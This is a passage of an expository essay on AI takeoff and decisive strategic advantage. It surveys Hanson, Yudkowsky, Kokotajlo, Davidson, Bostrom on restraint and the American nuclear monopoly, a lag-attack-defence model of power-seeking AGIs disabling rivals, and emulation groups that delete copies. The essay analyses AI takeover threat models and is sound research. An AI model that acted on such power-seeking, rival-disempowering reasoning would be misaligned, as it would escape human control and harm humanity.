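Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could become a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the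 first mouse most of them had seen. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed.

According to Hanson, good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, which Engelbart wasn't missing. The small insights usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, a project that cuts itself off from the community loses more than it gains. KatjaGrace quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

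Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools contributed too little to their own improvement. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) represents the strength of this kind of feedback as a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. There, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, it would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

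The speed also depends on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI would improve more slowly if it had to wait for new chip factories than if it could gain a great deal by rewriting its own software.

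Strong feedback still doesn't determine who benefits. The most advanced country generally isn't pulling further ahead, although we would expect it to if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. Yudkowsky's explanation is that knowledge crosses borders. He compared China, then growing at about 8% a year, with Australia, growing at 3%. China grew faster because it could easily import what others had already discovered. In contrast, human ancestors moved ever further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements could spread to the chimpanzees.

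The disagreement is therefore about whether AI projects would be more like countries or more like species. In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their systems are so different that one can't use another's improvements. A burst of progress near the end turns a seven-day lead into a very large one, and the leader can then shut down its competitors or restrict their growth. In the most global scenario, many similar systems trade improvements, and each developer earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local end, but he admitted that Hanson's arguments and the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him somewhat towards the global end.

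His main reason was that large enough returns overwhelm every other factor. If a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in the same five seconds. That must be right, since the formula gives the same result for a very short doubling time, but it doesn't show that returns are that large. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

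Most leading AI systems are now large neural networks of broadly similar design, and researchers carry techniques from one company to another, as Hanson expected. But the companies no longer publish many details of how they train their best models, which is closer to Yudkowsky's local scenario.

### Leads during a slower takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a decisive lead was possible even in a "soft" takeoff, which he defined as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to take over the world during and after the Industrial Revolution. In a soft takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. In his view, nobody took over the world in the industrial era because a country can't keep its inventions secret for decades. But he argued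 that one company might keep its ideas secret for the few years of a takeoff.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world discovers ten important ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the others can find 30 ideas in about four months. To be three years ahead at the new pace, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

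Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind supplied 90% of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks greatly.

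The same correction applies to the formula. A lag of four months and a doubling time of twelve months give a ratio of 1.26. If shared progress makes everything ten times faster, the lag falls to 12 days and the doubling time to 36, and the ratio is still 1.26. A faster takeoff makes the leader relatively stronger only if the lag shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time, so a good part of the acceleration has to be private to the leader.

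Kokotajlo still thought a single corporation that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. Leaks and spying might speed up less than research does, because they depend on people. A corporation that could never defeat a government in a war might still take control of one through lobbying and activism. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead of the others to win a war easily.

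### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson considers how the leading country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone if its economy became vastly larger than all the others combined. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

Under ordinary exponential growth, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that AGI could change this by letting countries turn output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which then produces more output. The growth rate would rise as the economy got bigger. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. His illustration uses the equation

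Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start and a is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the larger of two economies also grows faster. Suppose one bloc has 60 units of output, another has 40, and they neither trade nor share technology.

| Growth of the larger bloc | Its output | Output of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
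|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10-fold | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 100-fold | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 1,000-fold | 60,000 | 120 | 99.8% |

The smaller bloc triples its output but still becomes insignificant relative to the larger one. No real economy could follow the equation forever, since it implies infinite output at a finite date, but it would only need to hold for a while for this to happen.

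The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading without being outgrown. Davidson thinks one country could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable increase would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

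No country makes everything it needs. Advanced computer chips, for example, depend on companies in many countries. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It might also prefer to separate gradually. Davidson also considers whether a successful bloc would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal participants leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop any part of its economy from splitting off.

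Davidson finds technological diffusion much harder to answer. Followers can copy, buy or take apart technology that the leader had to discover. AGI would supply a great deal of thinking but would still need factories, raw materials and manual labour, most of which are outside any one country. American AI systems might help German workers build better robots in German factories, which would give Germany the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a coalition that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

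A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected diffusion to matter much less, because once AI systems had replaced a company's researchers, no human employees would know its secrets and no human spies could join its staff. This would stop leaks from the laboratory but do little about the robots in Germany.

It would be harder for a single company to become dominant than for a country. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. He later added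 that the AI available after a rapid improvement in software might double capital fast enough to make the scenario more plausible.

Space could make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country briefly had 90% of world output and used that time to take 90% of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share after others had caught up with its technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of the energy, because the others would have strong reasons to resist.

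### Leads among AI developers since 2025

So far, the leading AI companies have not stayed ahead for long. On LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models, at least three companies (xAI, Google and OpenAI) held first place at some point in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A leader three months ahead would reach Christiano's factor of 10,000 only if its capability doubled about every seven days.

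Davidson gives two examples of how followers catch up. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the amount of computing power used to answer a question. Davidson says the graph alone made it much easier to build similar systems.

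Gaps between public models are an imperfect guide, however, because companies may have better models that they haven't released. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for months. But Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model two days later, so OpenAI's lead over its rival was smaller than its lead over publicly available models.

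It is harder to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about companies' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research.

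The share of a project's work that AI does is not a measure of how much AI speeds the project up. If writing code takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster, because the other half, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results, takes as long as before. If a company sells the model behind this speed-up, its rivals can get the same benefit. For one project to pull ahead, its acceleration has to come largely from systems it keeps to itself.

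### Whether emulation would arrive suddenly

The argument so far assumes that capability rises along a curve, but with emulation it might not. What happens when emulation arrives may depend on which of the necessary technologies is finished last. This last point comes from Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which made it about AI.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argues that if hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. That will leave little computing power for running more copies, and growth can't outpace the supply of new hardware. If software is the last obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, so when they find them, there will be enough hardware to run many copies at once or a few very fast ones.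 Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang. He expects the missing ideas to arrive unpredictably, because adding researchers helps only to a limited extent. For example, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't do what 1,000 could do in ten.

The contrast is less sharp for current AI systems than it was in 2010. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so even a developer with just enough hardware to train the model could then run many copies.

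Sandberg notes that the argument applies to emulation too. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. If a project can only just afford to run one emulation when the technology is ready, the same budget will pay for 32 ten years later. If the neuroscience takes ten years longer than the hardware, the project can start with 32, and if it takes twenty years longer, with 1,024. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions that Bostrom thought the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling matured would affect how much warning people got. If hardware came last, they might see slow, expensive emulations for years, but if modelling came last, they might see only failures until one worked.

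Present evidence suggests that computing hardware will not be the last requirement for human emulation to be met. Researchers already name experimental data as the main barrier, and Schons says human emulation needs three capabilities, which are recording brain activity, reconstructing the brain's wiring and turning the results into a digital model. Companies already run clusters of 100,000 AI chips. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of memory, a cluster of that size has ten times the computing speed and nearly three to eight times the memory that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human-scale simulation. Moving data between the chips could slow the simulation badly, and a human emulation might need much more detail than the estimate assumes. But if the estimate is roughly right, the hardware overhang already exists and grows with each year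 of delay in neuroscience.

The computing overhang may not keep growing. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* combines uncertain estimates of computing power, scanning and neuroscience to predict when emulation could arrive. According to Hanson's *Computing cost floor soon*, the model gives a median date of 2059, if emulation ever arrives, with a 25% chance by 2047 and a 75% chance by 2074. Hanson mainly objects to Sandberg's assumption that the cost of computing will approach a permanent floor by about 2040. If it does, most of the model's arrival dates fall after computing has stopped getting cheaper. Further delay would then add to the overhang only if somebody built more computers.

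Emulation could arrive suddenly without giving one project a large lead. If several teams had already scanned brains and all lacked the same insight about how to model neurons, that insight might leak once one team found it, and many teams could have working emulations within weeks. If the obstacle were scanning, a follower would need its own expensive equipment and perhaps years to use it, unless it could steal the leader's finished file. One project is therefore more likely to have emulation to itself if the last obstacle is slow scanning rather than a missing insight.

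The formula for the ratio is of little use here, because a follower has no emulated workers until it has a working emulation, however close it is to success, and then it can run as many as its hardware allows. Until then the leader has a monopoly, whose value depends on how fast its emulations run as well as how many there are. If they think ten times as fast as people do, a four-month lag gives each of them more than three years of working time before the first competitor appears.

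## Whether a leader could shut out its rivals

A project with a decisive strategic advantage would become a singleton only if it used the advantage before its rivals caught up.

### Why an AI might not hold back

Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage gives several reasons why people who could take over the world might choose not to. For most people and states, extra resources matter less the more they already have, so a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. People may also refuse to do certain things whatever the gain. And they have reason to doubt that an unprecedented and irreversible act will turn out as planned, since successful revolutions often disappoint those who made them.

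Conspirators must also worry about each other. Bostrom imagines 60 people in a group of 100 taking power and excluding the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the remaining 15. Each of the original 100 therefore has a good reason to uphold the existing rules.

A superintelligent AI might have none of these reasons. It might always value having more resources, it might foresee the results of a takeover more clearly, and as a single agent it would have no fellow conspirators. A very large lead would also make a takeover easier and less harmful. Bostrom thinks a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would find this far more tempting than a nuclear war.

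This shows that an AI could lack human restraint, not that it would. An AI with modest goals or a strong aversion to risk might also hold back. And as long as a company or government controls the AI, the scruples of the people in charge still matter. The main change is that obedient machines could replace many of the people whose cooperation a takeover normally requires, so fewer people could refuse.

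Emulations are different, at least until someone edits them, because each inherits the caution and loyalties of the person it copies. Emulations of a hundred different people could split just as Bostrom's conspirators do.

Bostrom separates having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, combines the two, arguing that a capability its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. By this definition, a weapon that killed nearly everybody might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. The definition helps predict what somebody will do, but it makes the advantage depend on who is in office, which can change much faster than an arsenal. Pimpale also points out that waiting gives competitors time to catch up, so a leader has a strong incentive to use the first advantage that looks good enough.

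### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom uses the United States after it tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 as a historical test case. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 49 months later. He writes that in those months the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to acquire one.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive nuclear war, as did John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. The United States tried a gentler approach in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, it would have handed its nuclear weapons to an international agency, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he could see that the other members would outvote him.

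So no singleton formed, either by force or by consent. Human restraint may explain this, but only if the Americans could have won. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post about the chapter, one participant thought the Americans could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with their first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

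American planners reached a similar conclusion. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on about 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But it did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to do much to stop Soviet armies from advancing into western Europe. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) likewise argues that the gap between the two countries was too small to give the United States a dominant position.

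America's nuclear advantage may have been greatest after its monopoly ended. Pimpale, citing the historian Marc Trachtenberg, dates the period of American superiority from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, because for some years the Soviet Union had no practical way to deliver its bombs. Several senior officers favoured a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

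The years up to 1949 are therefore weak evidence about restraint, since the United States probably had no decisive advantage to forgo. They are better evidence that a revolutionary weapon can take years to become decisive, even when only one country has it. The early 1950s are a more convincing case of restraint, but Eisenhower's stated reason was the number of people who would die, and Bostrom thinks a large enough technological lead could avoid those deaths.

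### Rivals that can retaliate

A leader today would have to stop rivals that already have nuclear weapons from retaliating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would be possible only if a series of demanding technical conditions held.

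According to pimpale, a leader could escape retaliation in three ways. Its rival's leaders might be unable or unwilling to order a strike, the rival's weapons might not survive the first attack, or the leader might be able to defend itself against those weapons. Destroying the weapons in a first attack is hard partly because of submarines. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that missile submarines can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and that seawater blocks radar almost completely.

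It also wouldn't be enough for the leader to destroy most of its rival's weapons. If the rival had 200 warheads at sea and a first strike destroyed 95% of them, ten would be left, enough to destroy several cities. An advantage that would easily win a conventional war could therefore still be too small to create a singleton.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that the leader may need a swift and very substantial lead to shut out its rivals, because very advanced AI might be decisive against a country with today's AI but not against one whose systems are only slightly behind. Rivals might challenge even a lead that large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that states might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis.

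### The lag-attack-defence model

In *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft apparently never published in a journal, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to describe precisely the race between a leader and a follower. They consider AGI systems that plan ahead and seek power. The first will want to disable any rival that could interfere with its plans, and the second will want to protect itself before that happens. They use "attack" to mean an action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed its defence.

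Their simplest model has four quantities. Takeoff time is how long a system takes to become free to pursue its goals and capable of attacking or defending. The lag is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Attack time and defence time are how long each side then needs to plan and carry out its move. The leader can strike after takeoff time + attack time. The follower is safe after lag + takeoff time + defence time. If takeoff lasts equally long for both, it cancels, and a single power results when:

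attack time < lag + defence time

The lag gives the leader a head start, so a follower will lose even if it can defend itself just as fast as the leader can attack.

Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 days, and the follower is 51 days behind the leader. The follower is safe after 101 days, one day too late, and the leader becomes the only power. Now suppose both systems have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer. The attack takes 150 days, but the follower is safe after 126 days (51 + 75), so there are still several powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that limiting AGI systems' resources could make an outcome with several powers more likely.

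That proposal works only if attack takes longer than defence. If an attack takes 50 days and a defence 75, the leader wins however short the lag is, and it still wins if both take 50% longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that defence probably takes longer, in which case the proposal would have no effect.

Nobody knows the actual times, but it is possible to calculate a lower bound on the probability of a single power from guesses about which times are longest. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time exceeds the attack time. The draft gives these probabilities as an example:

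| Order, longest first | Probability | Single power? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes someone already confident that the lag will be months while attack and defence take days, and 0.90 of the total comes directly from that belief. Other guesses give very different answers. In another of the draft's examples, a single power is practically certain when the lag averages 60 units of time, attack 6 and defence 3, but its probability is about 0.003 when those averages are 15, 30 and 3.

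### When an attack is worth the risk

The simple model assumes that the leader attacks whenever it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the leader's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when:

*p* × value of victory + (1 − *p*) × value of a failed attack > value of not attacking

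Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it instead values a failed attack at −900, it needs a chance above 96%, and the 92% from the table is no longer enough.

Most of Bostrom's reasons for restraint fit this formula. Diminishing returns bring the value of not attacking closer to the value of victory, and doubt about the outcome lowers *p*. An absolute refusal to do certain things does not fit, because no value of *p* would overcome it.

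Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect an AGI to value victory far more than leaving its rival alone. If victory were worth 100, leaving the rival alone 10 and a failed attack 0, attacking would be the better choice whenever the chance of success was above 10%. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty. A follower should nearly always defend itself, because any chance of finishing in time is worth taking if the alternative is permanent defeat and defence takes few resources.

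Their preferred remedies therefore target the systems' values and beliefs. Developers might design AGI systems that have little use for unlimited resources. A system would lose more from a failed attack if the attack also ended valuable trade with the other systems. A system might also hesitate to attack if it didn't know whether it was ahead. The follower can win by attacking only if attack time plus lag is less than defence time, and it risks the leader striking first. So a system that might be the follower has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

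### Whether attack is faster than defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage of attack and defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may gain it as investment grows.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search at random and find the same number. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender has not repaired.

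| Flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, but eventually the attacker runs out of flaws that the defender has missed. AGI systems could search far more thoroughly than people can, which might put them near the bottom of the table. That weakens the case that defence would take longer than attack. However, repairs can introduce new flaws and take time to install everywhere.

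*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defences before anyone detects them. The chance of a breach depends strongly on the speed of detection relative to attack, especially when there are few defences. According to the paper, AI's effect on this ratio is hard to predict because many methods on both sides are already fast. Defenders can slow risky actions, for example by requiring human approval, and attackers often have to move slowly to avoid triggering alarms.

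This research is about computers, but a world order also depends on territory, factories and armies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that cybersecurity influenced their model, in which one successful attack or defence settles a conflict for good. They think a conflict between AGI and humanity would be more like a conventional war and would need a different model. The same goes for a conflict between countries. A nuclear-armed follower has a deterrent before anybody's takeoff begins, so the leader would have to overcome existing protection rather than strike before the follower can protect itself.

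### Two rivals, one round and no deals

The model also simplifies by considering only two systems. With more, the leader must defeat all the others to become the only power. If it had a 92% chance against each of five rivals, and these chances were independent, it would have a 66% chance of defeating all five. The chances would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software, because one method might then work against them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect greater variety among AGI systems to make several powers more likely. More competitors may also mean a shorter lag, since one of them is more likely to be close behind the leader.

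But having more systems also means there are more ways for a fight to start. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that the first AGI to begin a confrontation could force others to react and set off a cascade of conflict. This might produce neither a single winner nor a stable balance.

The model also assumes only one round, but a leader that failed might try again. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded. Repetition favours a single power if failure does the leader little harm, but if the follower can retaliate, or use the time to catch up, the leader may not get a second chance.

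The assumption that the systems cannot make deals also favours a single power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that a leader that had won concessions would still gain by attacking, so the follower has no reason to concede anything. The assumption also explains why they advise keeping AGI systems uncertain about each other's strength, even though political scientists usually expect such uncertainty to make war more likely. On the usual view, each side may overestimate its chances and reject a deal that both would prefer.

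### Why the speed of takeoff still matters

Takeoff time makes no difference in the model, whereas Bostrom treats it as one of the main factors in whether a single project wins. The disagreement largely disappears if the time needed for an attack can change too. The model keeps that time fixed as takeoff time varies, but a fast takeoff may produce systems much more capable than any others, and these could plan and carry out an attack more quickly.

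In the example with scarce resources, attack took 150 days, defence 75 and the lag was 51, so several powers survived. Suppose a faster takeoff produces systems that can do both jobs one and a half times as fast. Attack now takes 100 days and defence 50. If the lag is still 51 days, the leader wins. If everything in the race speeds up equally and the lag shrinks to 34 days, the follower is safe after 84 and several powers survive. So a fast takeoff favours a single power if it shortens attack time more than it shortens the lag, provided that attack takes longer than defence. (If defence takes longer, the leader wins anyway.)

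Bostrom's case of an accelerating takeoff suggests that the shape of takeoff matters too. In his example, the leader is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach the point at which its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader is therefore superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the first of these points. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff doesn't affect the lag between the projects or the time needed for attack or defence. But they assume that timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds, and they accept that the shape of takeoff matters if relative capability also affects the chance of success.

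The cancellation also requires both takeoffs to last equally long. A follower that copied the leader's methods might complete its takeoff 10% faster. This would save less than a day in a week-long takeoff but a year in a ten-year takeoff, enough to overtake a leader six months ahead.

How much faster emulations could carry out an attack depends on how much of it consists of thinking. Suppose an attack requires 300 days of planning at human speed and 100 days of building and moving equipment. Emulations that thought ten times as fast as people could do the planning in 30 days, but the rest would still take 100. Running them even faster would save at most another 30 days.

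### Whether several systems would be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humanity would be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that things go well, but if many survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. People could also form coalitions with other systems, as small countries do in international politics.

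The comparison depends first on whether the systems fail independently. If each of 20 independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. But developers use similar methods and data, so their systems may fail together. If all 20 were either aligned or misaligned together, the chance would be only 10%, the same as with a single system. If the systems were equally likely to be fully independent or fully linked, the chance would be 49%. More varied systems would be less likely to fail together, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that they might also be harder to align by one method.

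A friendly minority must also be able to protect people. Two aligned systems out of 20 might control a tenth of the resources, or nothing if the other 18 could take what they had. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that aligning a system may make it slightly less capable, which would further disadvantage humanity's allies. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the general point that many misaligned systems could disempower humanity as surely as one could. They might compete fiercely with each other and still leave people with no power.

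If the aligned minority did keep a secure tenth of the resources, humanity's side would get the same share on average from a single system, with a 10% chance of everything, as from many systems, with a guaranteed tenth. Many systems are better if the priority is for people to survive and live well, since a tenth of a superintelligent civilisation's resources would be plenty for that. Someone who thinks twice the resources can create twice as much value has no reason to prefer either outcome.

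Conflict between AGI systems could make one system safer than several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war between such systems might kill people who had no part in it, and they prefer several systems only on the assumption that these wars would be rare. In the independent case with 20 systems, having at least one ally would have to save humanity a little more than one time in nine for several systems to be safer than one. This required rate rises with each system's chance of being aligned. If that chance were 90%, humanity would have to survive competition among many systems more than 90% of the time, so even a modest risk of war could make one system safer.

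This suggests that having several systems is most useful when alignment is hard, yet *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much less optimistic about a stable multipolar world precisely because alignment is hard. The two positions address different questions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many power-seeking systems would be best if there must be at least one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also considers restricting who can develop such systems, which becomes harder with every additional developer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein agree, and so they doubt that adding more AGI projects would make humanity safer overall.

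## Copies of one emulated person as a single actor

Copies of one person have less reason to quarrel than emulations of different people, because they begin with the same memories, loyalties and values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims. He calls these groups superorganisms and compares them with ant colonies and multicellular bodies.

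### What a group gains by deleting its members

The simplest gain comes from running a worker only in its most productive state. People do worse work when they are tired, distracted or bored, and none while they sleep. A group of emulations could save a member's state at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and run a fresh copy from that state for each short task. The group would delete the copy once the task was done and use the hardware for the next one. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, a copy would first learn what the job required, and the group would then make further copies of the trained copy.

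If an ordinary emulation works eight hours a day and averages 60% of its peak while working, it does the equivalent of 4.8 hours of peak work. The same hardware running fresh copies round the clock would do five times as much. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy of emulations, estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. He calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and notes that they give up the chance to learn from their tasks.

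Better training could keep raising productivity for much longer. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, make the best one the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also test software changes that imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or altered genes. Most such changes would damage the copy, so the group could run many experiments only if it deleted the failures. If each round raised productivity by 5%, twenty rounds would multiply it by 2.7. However, the best score in a million trials would be partly due to luck, and later rounds would probably bring smaller gains. Shulman adds that some discoveries would work only on the person they came from, which would give that lineage an advantage its rivals couldn't copy.

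A government that hires a million human police officers has to judge the loyalty of each one. With emulations, it could put one saved mind through long psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect the software directly, and then employ a million copies that all start with the motives it had tested. The copies would diverge as they had different experiences, so each would agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state.

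Each reset would also erase what the officer had learned. Someone would have to keep updating the saved state with changes in the law or new kinds of fraud, and every update could shift its values and would need new tests. Using identical copies is also dangerous, because anyone who found an argument or trick that made one copy disloyal could probably use it on all of them. And a staged temptation is a poor test of loyalty if the emulation can tell it's staged. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. An emulation with a strange opportunity to cheat would then suspect a test and behave well.

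### Why members might accept deletion

Few people today would agree to live for an hour and then disappear. Some emulations might agree because of what they believe about personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as overlapping chains of memory, rather than identity itself. Shulman writes that, on a view like this, deleting an emulation and running a copy made the night before may be no worse than waking up with no memory of a drunken evening.

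He cites a survey of philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the journey. A deleted emulation may leave only other copies of the same original, which never had its experiences, and the survey didn't ask about that situation.

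Copies can be devoted to a cause without holding any particular theory of personal identity. If a soldier would die for her country, a hundred million copies of her might each do the same, provided that other copies could take up their projects and commitments. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to encourage such devotion. If A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both, A will want B and C to care equally about each other, and may arrange for them to be trained to do so.

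These motives would affect cooperation differently. An emulation that sees deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening might accept it gladly, perhaps for a fee, without caring about the group's aims. Only devotion would make copies work together for a political goal when they could gain more by defecting.

### Subsistence wages and small advantages

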